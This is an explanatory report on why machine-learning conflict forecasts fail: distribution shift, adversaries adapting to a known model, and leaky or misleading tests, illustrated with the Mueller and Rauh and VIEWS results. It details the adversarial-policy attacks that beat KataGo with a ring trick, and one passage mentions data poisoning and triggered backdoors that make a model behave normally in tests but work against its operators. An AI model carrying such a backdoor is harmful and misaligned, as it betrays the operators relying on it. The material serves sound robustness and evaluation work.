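Even a detailed conflict record can measure the wrong thing. In the Vietnam War, American commanders pursued a strategy of attrition, trying to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and its allies in the South could replace them. The war had no steadily advancing front line to show who was winning, so the number of enemy dead became a leading measure of progress. Units were under pressure to report high numbers, and they did so. For his book *The War Managers* (1977), the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed American generals who had served in Vietnam. Only about 2 per cent thought the count was a valid measure of progress, and most said that units often inflated it.

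Even accurate body counts would have been a poor measure of progress in the war. Pentagon analysts found that the communist side started most of the fighting, so it could limit its losses by fighting less. The war depended more on how many losses the leaders in Hanoi would accept, how long American voters would support the effort, and whether the South Vietnamese government could win over its own population. During the Tet Offensive of early 1968, communist forces suffered very heavy losses and failed to hold the cities they attacked. By the body count, Tet was an American success, but two months after it began, President Johnson restricted the bombing of North Vietnam and announced that he would not run again.

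Many current forecasters predict deaths, partly because deaths are easier to compare across countries than fear, support or political control. The ViEWS project, for example, predicts them using UCDP's figures. ACLED calls death figures "typically the most biased and least accurate component of conflict reporting" and warns that armed groups manipulate them. Death forecasts are still useful for planning hospitals or food aid, but they become misleading when a minister takes a falling forecast as a sign that an adversary is giving up. If the hostile neighbour stops shelling the border and starts burning depots, expected deaths fall even though its aim hasn't changed.

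### What better data can repair

Better data would remove several of these faults. A defence ministry can lower the death threshold, add classified reports and lists of sabotage and cyber incidents, and leave unknown values blank instead of entering zero. It can also keep dated copies of the data, so that later revisions do not hide what was known at the time. Software can shorten the delay. GDELT Cloud automatically turns clusters of news stories into conflict records with categories like ACLED's. Someone still has to check the output, because automatic systems let in material that a trained researcher would reject.

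Adding missing events to the data can create a false trend. Most lists of Russian sabotage begin in 2022, the year ACLED's coverage became global. If a developer adds them to an older table, the model may treat the start of counting as the start of sabotage. Drone sightings carry a similar risk because people report more drones once officials tell them to look. The developer can mark the date when collection changed, or train the model only on years with consistent rules. The second option leaves a few years of data on a single campaign, which is very little evidence of how another state would behave.

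Attackers create other gaps deliberately. *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (Vlasenko, 2025) describes a network that recruits through organised crime and uses Russian-speaking men with criminal records. Just before the opening ceremony of the 2024 Paris Olympics, arsonists burnt railway cables around the city and disrupted high-speed trains for three days. According to ACLED, far-left groups claimed responsibility, but French authorities did not rule out Russian involvement. More records of railway fires would not identify the arsonists. An investigation might, but perhaps only after the government has had to respond.

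Better coding of past events also cannot produce examples of attacks that have not happened. A flawless record of Gaza up to September 2023 would still have contained no mass assault like that of 7 October.

A buyer can find the repairable gaps by choosing ten incidents that mattered to the government in the past few years and asking the supplier to point to each one in the training table after all filtering. If the Baltic cable cuts are missing, a low forecast for Finland is no evidence that its cables are safe, and whoever briefs the minister should tell her so.

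## How future conflicts can differ from the training data

Even a complete conflict record would describe only past conflicts. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025), a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns commanders about "context shifts" because AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. Statisticians sort these differences into three types. Analysts can correct for some of them in advance, but they may not detect a change in what the warning signs mean until the new conflict has produced outcomes.

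### Three kinds of change

Let x stand for what a model receives about a case, such as the number of troops near the border and whether there are field hospitals. Let y stand for the outcome, which is 1 if an attack follows within three months and 0 if it does not. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of each combination of signs and outcome, and it splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

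P(x) is how often the signs appear, and P(y | x) is how often an attack follows them. A forecaster learns P(y | x) from past cases and applies it to new ones.

A *change in inputs*, or covariate shift, alters P(x) but not P(y | x). Suppose the hostile neighbour enlarges its army, so that its yearly exercise near the border grows from 20,000 troops to 60,000. The true link between exercise size and the risk of attack may not have changed, but a model whose training data stop at about 20,000 has to extrapolate. If the record contains a few large exercises from elsewhere, a developer can give them more weight in training. Otherwise, the estimate depends on the shape of the curve the algorithm happened to fit.

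A *change in how often outcomes occur*, or prior probability shift, alters P(y), the probability of each outcome, but not P(x | y), the probability of seeing particular signs before that outcome. Suppose the record shows attacks in 2 per cent of periods, with field hospitals appearing before 80 per cent of attacks and in 10 per cent of quiet periods. When field hospitals appear, the chance of attack is then 0.8 × 0.02 / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98), or about 14 per cent. If an ally withdraws its promise to defend the country and attacks become five times as frequent, the base rate rises to 10 per cent and the chance of attack when hospitals appear rises to about 47 per cent. An analyst can correct for this by changing only the base rate, but has to guess the new rate if the ally has never withdrawn its promise before.

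*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), a machine-learning paper, defines all three types and calls the difference between these two subtle. In the example, P(y | x) rises from 14 to 47 per cent even though the neighbour prepares for war exactly as before.

A *change in what inputs mean*, or concept shift, alters P(y | x). Suppose the neighbour notices that field hospitals worry its opponents, and starts setting them up in 80 per cent of quiet periods, the same rate as before attacks. Seeing hospitals then leaves the chance of an attack at the base rate of 2 per cent, but the old model still gives 14 per cent. If the neighbour later stops using hospitals before real attacks, they become a sign that an attack is less likely. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes concept shift as the hardest type, since no method can cope with arbitrary changes in how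 inputs relate to outcomes. The model has to be retrained, for example on new cases with known outcomes.

Real conflicts combine these changes. In *How the Nature of Warfare Affects the AI Optimism* (2026), an opinion piece for the Australian defence website The Forge, Shaheer Ahmad describes the India–Pakistan crisis of 2025 as the first in which each side fired surface-to-surface missiles and attack drones at the other's military sites. If so, a model trained on their earlier crises would have had no examples of such an exchange or its aftermath. This supports the claim that the older data were a poor guide to this crisis, but not Ahmad's broader conclusion that data and computing power cannot solve war at all. He also does not show that human commanders foresaw the crisis.

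Training only on recent data reduces the mismatch but leaves less to learn from. RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* found distribution shift in cybersecurity datasets and noted that the need for recent data limits how much is available. The problem is worse for war, where a ministry that uses only the past five years of attacks by its neighbour may have one case or none.

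### A limit on the error that nobody can calculate in advance

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard limit on how badly a model can do in a new setting. For a rule h that answers yes or no, it is:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

S is the source (past conflicts), T is the target (the new conflict), and each ε is the share of cases that the rule gets wrong. The rule's error in the new conflict is at most the sum of its error on past conflicts, a measure of how much the new inputs differ from the old ones, and the lowest combined error that any single rule could achieve on past and new conflicts.

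The middle term, half of d(S, T), depends on the family of rules from which the algorithm chooses. It is the largest gap, for any two rules in the family, between how often they disagree about past cases and how often they disagree about new ones. If two rules disagree about 1 per cent of past cases and 40 per cent of new ones, the term is at least 39 percentage points. The algorithm could hardly distinguish these rules using past data, but its choice between them matters a great deal for the new cases.

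For λ, find the rule h* in the family with the lowest total error across both settings:

λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*)

A large λ means that no rule in the family works well for both the old conflicts and the new one.

If past error is 5 per cent, the difference in inputs is 15 points and λ is 4 points (all invented values), the new error is at most 24 per cent. If the neighbour has changed what its signals mean and λ is 50 points, the limit rises to 70 per cent. The true error could be far lower in either case. The formula also treats missed attacks and false alarms as equally bad. If attacks follow in 2 per cent of cases, a model that never warns has an error of only 2 per cent.

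Before the new conflict, a ministry can measure only the past error. Estimating d(S, T) requires inputs from the new conflict, though not outcomes, so analysts could begin once the signs started to arrive. They would need a great many of them. When analysts estimate the difference from m old and m new cases, Ben-David and colleagues add this allowance for chance:

4 √[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]

Here v measures how flexible the family of rules is, and δ is the accepted risk that the limit fails. A weighted score over nine indicators has a v of 10. With 1,000 cases on each side and a δ of 5 per cent, the allowance alone is about 158 percentage points, which makes the guarantee worthless. Cutting the allowance to 10 points takes roughly 440,000 cases on each side.

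λ depends on outcomes in the new conflict, which nobody knows beforehand. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) acknowledges the same problem for a related limit, whose last term nobody can estimate or control without outcomes from the new setting. Anyone who uses such a formula to defend a model before a war therefore assumes that the old and new conflicts follow similar rules, which is the point in doubt.

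Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, examined a direct comparison of how inputs relate to outcomes in the old and new settings. They showed that this comparison fails when new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones, because past data do not determine the probability of an outcome given those inputs. Their alternative matches new cases mainly with similar old ones and compares the outcomes. In a test, they trained a model on 60 enzyme families, applied it to 120 others, and traced its failures to changes in how inputs related to outcomes. But their method also needs outcomes from both settings, so a ministry could use it to review a model during a long conflict but not to approve one beforehand.

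### When the adversary causes the change

An adversary can use what it knows about the defender's model to choose how the next conflict will differ from past ones. A hypothetical game with two routes shows the consequences.

A defender has enough troops to guard one of two routes across a border each night. Guards stop any attack on their route, and an attack on the other route succeeds. In the past, 90 per cent of attacks came by route A and 10 per cent by route B. If the defender guards A with probability p and B otherwise, the share of attacks stopped is:

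- 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) if the attacker repeats the past pattern
- the smaller of p and 1 − p if the attacker knows p and picks the weaker route

| How often the defender guards A | Attacks stopped if the past pattern continues | Attacks stopped if the attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 90% | 0% |
| 75% of nights | 70% | 25% |
| 50% of nights | 50% | 50% |

Suppose an attacker used route A in 90 of 100 past attacks and route B in the other 10, and the defender can guard only one route each night. A model that maximises success on this record recommends always guarding A, which stops no attacks if the attacker switches entirely to B. Choosing a route at random each night, with equal odds, stops half of attacks on average whichever route the attacker uses. Compared with always guarding A, this stops 40 fewer attacks in every 100 if the old pattern continues, and 50 more if the attacker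 switches to B.

Which is better depends on the probability q that the attacker adapts. Always guarding A stops 0.9(1 − q) of attacks on average, which is less than half when q exceeds 4/9, or about 44 per cent. The past attacks cannot be used to estimate q, because they happened before the defender adopted the model.

Retraining does not solve this, because after a season of attacks by route B, a retrained model recommends guarding B and the attacker goes back to A. The half-and-half defence works only if the attacker cannot find out each night's choice, so strict alternation between the routes fails as soon as the attacker notices the pattern.

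The right mixture changes if the losses at A and B differ. Suppose a breakthrough at B, which leads to a power station, causes a loss of 2 and one at A causes a loss of 1. Guarding A on a third of nights and B on two-thirds limits the expected loss to 0.67 per attack by either route. Guarding each on half of nights raises the expected loss from an attack through B to 1. The defender cannot get the sizes of these losses from the model's data and has to decide them before calculating a safe mixture.

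A strategy's *exploitability* is how much more an opponent can win against it, by choosing the best response, than against the safest possible strategy. A defender who always guards A lets the attacker succeed every time instead of half the time, so that strategy's exploitability is 50 percentage points. Average results can hide this weakness. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) found that closely matched programs for a card game were 28 points apart against an opponent that learned to exploit them, although this result comes from only one run per program.

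### How weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. It has far too many positions for anyone to calculate a program's exploitability exactly, so researchers train attackers against the program and see how well they do. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human player.

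The researchers' attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves in those games. It could query KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to the network's internal values. The researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

The attacker first learned to trick KataGo into passing its turn too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule against such passes, and this attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. The new attacker won 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, already a superhuman level. With 10 million steps, which can take over an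 hour per move, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the new attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

The attacker was weak at Go in general and lost to human amateurs. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and it often lowered this estimate only one move before losing the ring. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

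KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. A version from May 2023 won all 50 games against the original attacker while using only 32 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same version when that version used 4,096 steps per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of that defence and two others. They ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the defending program then trained against it. They also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They trained new attackers against each defence.

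| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move (defender) | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attack positions, 2023 version | A trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on known attack positions, 2024 version | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
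| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of network | A variant of the ring | 65,536 | 78% |

More search cut the separate attacker's success rate from 81 to 4 per cent, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any unchanging attack took little effort. But new attackers broke every defence in at least some conditions, mostly with variations on the ring that a human could easily answer. Tseng and colleagues suggested training against a much wider range of attacks, or updating the defending program while opponents are learning to beat it, but tested neither idea.

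### What a board game shows about war

The Go results show that a model with an excellent average record can still be unsafe against an opponent looking for its weaknesses. KataGo had beaten almost everyone, and its confidence gave little warning of defeat. A military model's confidence score may be unreliable in the same way.

Tseng and colleagues argued that Go should be an easy setting for building a robust program, since the rules are fixed, each turn offers a limited set of moves and one side's gain is the other's loss. They therefore expected robustness to be harder to achieve in open-ended settings. That is plausible for the defender, but the attackers in Go also had advantages that a hostile state would lack. They could practise repeatedly against an exact copy of an opponent that never changed, and they learned the result of each game. A hostile state may get only one real attempt,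 against a staff that can change its plans, and may never find out whether a bluff worked.

An opponent can exploit a model much more easily if it can practise on that model. If a ministry uses a commercial model, the neighbour may be able to buy the same one. The Go attacker did less well against programs it had not practised on, winning only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. People who understood the ring trick had more success with it against other programs.

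An adversary could also create a weakness instead of searching for one. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, an adversary can corrupt a model's training data, feed the model misleading inputs such as false sensor readings during operations, or tamper with it so that it behaves normally in tests but works against its operators once a particular trigger appears.

War also differs from a zero-sum game in that both sides can lose, so both may want to avoid fighting. Sending troops to guard route B or mobilising the reserves could provoke an attack. The experiments did not measure how often an adversary would find a usable weakness in a warning model.

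### Actions that nobody has tried

Developers may use a log of what commanders did in past crises, and how each crisis ended, to train a model that recommends actions. The log contains results only for the actions commanders took. The model has to extrapolate the results of any other action, and developers can't check those estimates with the log alone.

Picking the action with the highest estimate makes the problem worse. Suppose the log contains many cases of reinforcing the border, and the model correctly values this at 55 out of 100. Ten other actions, such as a night raid or a blockade of one port, never appear. Each is worth 50, and the model's estimate for each is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low, independently of the others. These estimates are right on average, but the chance that at least one of them is 60 is 1 − (½)^10, or 99.9 per cent. The commander will therefore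 almost always receive a recommendation for an untried action that looks 5 points better than reinforcing the border but is 5 points worse.

The log may also omit the reasons behind a decision. Suppose commanders ordered raids only after an informant reported that the enemy garrison was short of ammunition, and nine raids out of ten succeeded. If nobody recorded the reports, the model learns that raids succeed 90 per cent of the time and recommends one against a fully supplied garrison, even though the log contains no raids on such a garrison.

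A program can test a doubtful move in a practice game, but a government cannot launch a raid just to improve its data. A developer can instead subtract a penalty from the scores of actions with little evidence behind them. In the example, taking 15 points off each untried action makes reinforcement the highest-scoring option again. However, the system may then never suggest a good idea that is missing from its data, such as a private message to the neighbour's government. Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly warn that a system rewarded for following existing doctrine may do badly against irregular tactics.

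A buyer can ask the supplier to show, beside each recommended option, how many examples the training data contains of someone taking that action in similar circumstances. If the number is zero, the model's score for that option is a guess, and the commander should know that before comparing it with the other scores.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Software can flag differences between incoming data and the training data. Ben-David and colleagues described a method that trains a second model to tell old cases from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the best rule available puts a share e of the cases in the wrong group, the measured difference is 2(1 − 2e). This is 0 when the rule does no better than chance and 2 when it separates the groups perfectly. An error rate of 10 per cent gives 1.6.

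This method needs a batch of new cases. For a single new case, software can measure how much the case differs from the most similar ones in the training data. Either check could detect the exercise that grew from 20,000 troops to 60,000, a broken sensor that reports zero everywhere, or a region that the training data never covered. RAND found that shifts are easier to detect in some datasets than in others.

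These checks examine P(x), so they cannot detect a change in P(y | x) while the inputs look the same. If the neighbour holds its usual exercise with the usual number of troops and then uses it to launch an attack, the data look normal until the attack begins. They also miss anything the table has no column for, such as a cut cable when the model uses only data on troop movements. An adversary that knows about the detector can try to make its preparations look routine.

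Many unfamiliar inputs are harmless. Suppose a dangerous new tactic first appears in one week out of 1,000, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs flags 80 per cent of such weeks and 5 per cent of ordinary ones. Over 1,000 weeks, it would produce an average of about 50 false flags and 0.8 true ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of flags would point to real danger. Officers who check 50 harmless flags in a row may stop looking carefully.

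Inspecting a model's internal activity may eventually help. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activity on positions with a ring and on nearly identical positions without one, and found clear differences in a few parts of the network. They did not use these differences to build a warning system, and they knew which positions to compare because they had already found the attack.

When a detector raises a flag, the analyst should set the forecast aside until someone has examined the case. Even without a flag, the analyst needs evidence from outside the model about whether familiar signs still mean what they used to.

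## Testing the model where history gives little help

Suppliers usually give buyers a single test score as evidence that a warning model works. That score can be excellent even if the model does little better than chance at predicting violence in peaceful countries, because most outbreaks happen in places that were recently at war.

### Most outbreaks follow recent violence

In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) measured how much of the forecasting task is easy. Using UCDP's event data, they counted an onset whenever a country had a month with at least one conflict death straight after a month with none. They found 2,112 onsets, which followed 3.8 per cent of peaceful country-months.

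Just after a conflict ends, the chance that violence starts again in the next month is close to 40 per cent. This monthly risk falls to about 0.5 per cent after two years without violence and about 0.2 per cent after ten. Almost 90 per cent of onsets happen within two years of the previous conflict. Mueller and Rauh call onsets after ten peaceful years the "hard problem". A government that fears a first attack after decades of peace needs a model that can predict this kind of onset.

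Their own model used three numbers to describe a country's history: the months since its last conflict death, since its last month with at least 50 deaths, and since its last month with at least 500. They added more than four million news articles, about four-fifths of them from BBC Monitor, which translates local media from over 150 countries. A program sorted the articles' vocabulary into 30 topics by finding words that tend to appear together. One topic contains words like "kill" and "terrorist", and another contains "export" and "tariff". The model uses each topic's share of a country's coverage every month, so it can detect when coverage shifts from trade to terrorism.

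A *random forest* turned these figures into a probability. This one consists of 400 decision trees, each of which sorts past months using up to eight successive yes-or-no questions. One question might be whether the last conflict death was less than six months ago, and the next whether terrorism takes up more than a tenth of the coverage. Each branch ends in a group of similar months, and the tree's estimate is the share of those months that came just before an onset. The forest averages the 400 estimates. Newspapers wrote almost twice as much about terrorism before hard onsets as in peaceful months. News about the economy, trade and transport tended to decrease before onsets.

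Mueller and Rauh scored the forecasts by their AUC, the area under a curve that plots onsets caught against false alarms. The AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen month before an onset than to a randomly chosen quiet month. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Information used | All cases, next month | Hard cases, next month | All cases, next year | Hard cases, next year |
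|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| News | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

In the hard cases, the four million articles raised the AUC from 0.53 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.44–0.63) to 0.79 (0.71–0.86). The overall monthly figure did not improve because most onsets in the test come from countries with recent violence and most quiet months come from peaceful ones, so the time since the last death is enough to rank most pairs correctly.

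Extending the forecast from a month to a year raises the overall AUC but lowers the combined model's AUC on hard cases. At a year, the combined model scores 0.71 on those cases against 0.62 for history alone, a smaller advantage than at a month, and the confidence intervals overlap. The evidence that news helps is therefore much weaker for someone who needs a year's warning.

Adding data on infant mortality, political institutions and commodity prices did not consistently improve the forecasts either. When Mueller and Rauh replaced the random forest with a simpler statistical method, adding conflict history to the news data cut the AUC for hard cases from 0.74 to 0.64.

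### What an alarm is worth

The AUC only describes how well a model ranks cases. Someone still has to choose the level of risk that triggers an alarm, and the value of that alarm depends heavily on the base rate.

Suppose a model catches 80 per cent of conflict onsets and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet months. Just after a conflict, the base rate is 40 per cent, so an onset follows 4,000 of every 10,000 country-months. The model catches 3,200 of these onsets and raises 300 false alarms in the 6,000 quiet months, so about 91 per cent of its alarms are right.

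Now take 10,000 country-months in places that have been peaceful for ten years, where the base rate is 0.2 per cent. Only 20 come before an onset. The model catches 16 and raises 499 false alarms, so about 3 per cent of its alarms are right. In general, as in the earlier field-hospital example:

share of alarms that are right = sb / [sb + f(1 − b)]

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of onsets caught and f is the share of quiet months with a false alarm. For half of the alarms in the peaceful group to be right, f would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.16 per cent. The calculation also overstates the model's performance, because it assumes that the model catches 80 per cent of onsets in both groups, when models usually catch a smaller share of hard onsets.

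In the peaceful group, a model that never warns is again more accurate than this one, being right in 99.8 per cent of months against about 95 per cent. The absence of an alarm is also less reassuring just after a conflict than in the peaceful group, because 12 per cent of months without an alarm (800 out of 6,500) still have an onset.

An alarm that is right 3 per cent of the time still marks a risk about 15 times higher than usual. It may justify a week of an analyst's time but not mobilisation. Mueller and Rauh offered a rule for choosing the alarm level. If acting costs I, a conflict causes damage V and acting prevents a share p of the conflicts that would otherwise start, then acting pays when the risk is greater than I / (pV). They assumed a cost of $1 billion, damage of $100 billion and a success rate of one in four, which gives a threshold of 4 per cent, above the 3 per cent risk in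 this example. If action works only one time in 20, the threshold rises to 20 per cent.

When they searched their own forecasts for the cheapest alarm level, they found 4.7 per cent in the first case and close to 20 per cent in the second. The match with the formula suggests that their probabilities were roughly right around those levels. An onset followed 16 per cent of the alarms in their example, but most of those alarms concerned countries just out of conflict, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the forecasts work in the hard cases.

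### The VIEWS competitions

Mueller and Rauh tested their own model, while the ViEWS project (now spelled VIEWS) has twice invited research teams to compete on a common task. In the first competition, teams forecast changes in the number of conflict deaths in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that most entries scored worse on common measures than a forecast of no change.

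*The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted*, published by PRIO, the Oslo research institute that hosts VIEWS, is more hopeful. It reports that models did learn to predict changes better than a baseline, though there is probably a limit to how well they can do. Both accounts can be true, because the result depends on the measure and the baseline. At country level, every entry beat the organisers' own benchmark model on the main measures, but did worse than a forecast of no change on a measure with an extra penalty for getting the direction of change wrong.

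A forecast of no change is hard to beat because most places have no conflict deaths in most months. In the VIEWS data, 87 per cent of country-months have none, as do 99 per cent of monthly records for map squares about 55 kilometres across.

In the second competition, 13 teams forecast the number of deaths in each month from July 2024 to June 2025. PRIO (2024) put the forecasts on a public dashboard and planned to score them as UCDP released each month's deaths. The teams had to submit a range of possible death tolls with their probabilities, because an average can hide a small chance of disaster. A 60 per cent chance of 2 deaths and a 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths both give an average of 1.2 deaths, but require very different preparations.

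The main measure was the *continuous ranked probability score*, for which lower is better:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x)]² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of at most x deaths. H(x) is 0 when x is below the actual number of deaths and 1 otherwise. Hegre and colleagues illustrate the score with two forecasts. The first gives a 90 per cent chance of no deaths and a 10 per cent chance of 101. It scores 0.1² × 101 = 1.01 if nobody dies and 0.9² × 101 = 81.81 if 101 people do. The second gives equal chances to no deaths and 120 deaths, and scores 30 either way.

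If peaceful and violent months are equally common, the second forecast has the better average score, 30 against 41.41. If 87 per cent of months are peaceful, as in the VIEWS data, the first has the better average, 11.5 against 30. That ranking is fair for the average month, but in the violent months the first forecast's score was almost three times as bad as the second's.

In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, the preprint of the same article, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) scored several very simple forecasts on earlier years. Each forecast for a calendar year used only data up to the previous October.

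| Year | No deaths anywhere | Deaths continue at October's level | Any of the country's past 12 months, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 14.5 |
| 2019 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| 2020 | 32.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 |
| 2021 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 76.9 |
| 2022 | 121.0 | 131.0 | 124.0 |
| 2023 | 53.5 | 679.0 | 50.4 |

A buyer who tested only on 2019 would have thought that repeating October's deaths was nearly as good as using the past 12 months. In 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a forecast of peace everywhere did slightly better than both. The October forecast's score of 679 in 2023 probably reflects the heavy fighting in Ethiopia in October 2022. The forecast repeated those deaths for a year, although a truce followed in November.

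The forecast in the last column, which the organisers call "Conflictology", had the best average over the six years. In February 2025, with only part of the competition period scored, PRIO reported that Conflictology was also leading the second competition, both for countries and for smaller areas. It was ahead of every research team, including those using the newest machine-learning methods. Hegre and colleagues planned a full evaluation for autumn 2025, and a buyer would need to check the final ranking before relying on this lead.

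Even if Conflictology kept its lead, its country version could never warn of a first outbreak, because it forecasts zero deaths with complete certainty for any country that had none in the past 12 months. Mueller and Rauh also entered a newer version of their news model with two colleagues, but PRIO named other models as the closest rivals at both levels. The main score measures errors in the number of deaths, so skill at predicting small first outbreaks probably counted for little.

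### Choosing which cases to hold out

In a held-out test, developers set some cases aside during training and use them only for scoring. Picking those cases at random does not work for conflict data, because neighbouring months of the same war look alike. If March is in the training data and April is in the test, the model can score well just by matching April to March. This is an example of *leakage*, in which information about the test cases gets into the training and makes a model look better in the test than it will be in use.

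A buyer can ask for four separate tests:

| Cases held out | What the test reveals | How leakage spoils it |
|---|---|---|
| Later years | Whether patterns from the past still hold | Revised data, or settings chosen after seeing the test years |
| Countries without recent violence | Whether the model adds anything to conflict history | Choosing the countries with knowledge of what happened later |
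| A whole type of conflict, such as wars between states | Whether the model copes with a kind of war it has not seen | Traces of the same wars in neighbours' data or news topics |
| One government or armed group | How far the model depends on that actor's past habits | Proxies, former names and the opponent's records |

Mueller and Rauh trained their model on data up to one month and forecast the next, then added the new data and repeated this each month from February 2005 to August 2020. They chose the model's settings using only data from before February 2005. They also rebuilt the news topics every month, because topics drawn from the whole archive would reflect later events. For example, their health topic gained many words about the pandemic between January and April 2020.

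Mueller and Rauh warned that compilers later revise many economic and political variables, so a model that learns from today's version of an old table may use information that nobody had at the time. Using copies of the data saved at the time prevents this. The test should also allow for the delay before data arrive, as VIEWS did by using data only up to October for forecasts that began in January.

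Testing a model on one later period is not enough. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) tested a forecasting model on a single year, from August 2024 to July 2025. Ukraine had 57,166 deaths in that year, more than the next four countries combined, so the average error in predicted deaths depends heavily on Ukraine. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) used four separate six-month periods in 2022 and 2023, which gives a better idea of how much performance varies. It compared its model with live VIEWS forecasts, made before the events. Developers who test a new model on past years can adjust it after seeing the outcomes, which may give it an advantage over live forecasts.

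The test on peaceful countries needs a selection rule that an analyst could have applied on the day of the forecast, such as no conflict deaths in the previous ten years. If a developer instead picks countries that stayed peaceful up to the present, the test will contain no conflict onsets and can't show whether the model would miss them. The test will also count countries below the dataset's death threshold as peaceful.

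Mueller and Rauh added deaths from terrorist attacks to deaths from ordinary fighting, so their scores do not show how well the model handles either one separately. Holding out one type of conflict addresses this gap. To test a model on wars between states, for example, a developer would remove all such wars from the training data, along with any column that reveals them indirectly, such as one recording a war in a neighbouring country.

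The test on a single actor matters most for models that learn how particular opponents fight. One entry in the second VIEWS competition, for example, grouped pairs of warring parties by their patterns of violence. If a hostile neighbour is the main worry, the supplier should train a version without any of the neighbour's conflicts and see how well it forecasts them. For a conflict in 2022, this version should learn only from other countries' conflicts before 2022. A large drop in performance means the model relies on the neighbour's past behaviour. The test can't show what the neighbour would do if it knew about the model.

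All four tests may leave very few onsets to score. If the model catches 8 out of 10, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 44 to 97 per cent. The supplier should therefore give the counts as well as the percentages. Each time developers look at the results and change the model, the held-out cases become a little more like training data. A ministry can prevent this by keeping one set of cases to itself and testing the model on it only once.

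It can also run the model for a year without acting on the output, which rules out most leakage. But 30 peaceful countries give only 360 country-months in a year, so at a base rate of 0.2 per cent fewer than one onset is expected. A trial year would show how often the model raises false alarms, but almost nothing about how many onsets it catches. Such forward tests matter even more for language models, because their training text may already describe the held-out events.

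### Reporting calibration and missed onsets

Every test needs simple forecasts for comparison. The obvious one is a forecast of no change, but it never predicts the onset of a conflict, so any model that sometimes predicts one will catch more onsets. A second forecast should give each country the usual risk for the time since its last conflict. A model that cannot beat this second forecast in the hard cases adds nothing that a desk officer could not get from a chart of those risks.

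The supplier should then report *calibration*, which is how well the stated probabilities match what happened. If a model gave a 1 per cent risk of conflict onset in each of 500 country-months, about five onsets should have followed. If those probabilities were right and the months were independent, ten or more onsets would occur only about 3 per cent of the time, so that many would suggest that the model understates the risk.

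A model can rank cases by risk well and still give inaccurate probabilities. One of the methods Mueller and Rauh tried ranked cases about as well as the random forest, with an AUC of 0.92 overall and 0.81 in the hard cases. But most of its probabilities were between 40 and 50 per cent, although onsets follow only 3 to 4 per cent of peaceful months. A minister who took those probabilities literally would have greatly overestimated the risk of war almost everywhere.

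A model that is well calibrated on average may still give risks that are too low for peaceful countries and too high for those just out of war, so the supplier should report calibration separately for each group. PRIO (2025) said that VIEWS forecasts tend to be conservative, and reported that the projected death toll in Sudan for 2026 had more than doubled in a month.

Evaluations should list missed onsets by name and date, because a percentage does not show whether the misses have something in common. Mueller and Rauh found nine onsets among their 10,000 lowest-risk forecasts and saw no clear common features. They also described two individual errors. Their model did not predict the violence in Belarus in August 2020. Its risk estimate for Lesotho stayed high for a long time around an attempted coup in 2014, which counts as a false alarm because UCDP recorded no onset there that year, although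 the warning might still have been useful to an embassy in the country.

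## Judging strategic advice from language models

A supplier can test a statistical forecaster by removing a war from its training data and checking how well the model predicts it. To do the same with a large language model, the developer would have to remove every news story, memoir and novel that mentions the war and retrain the model. Researchers have therefore mostly tested language models by letting them run imaginary countries and counting how often they escalate.

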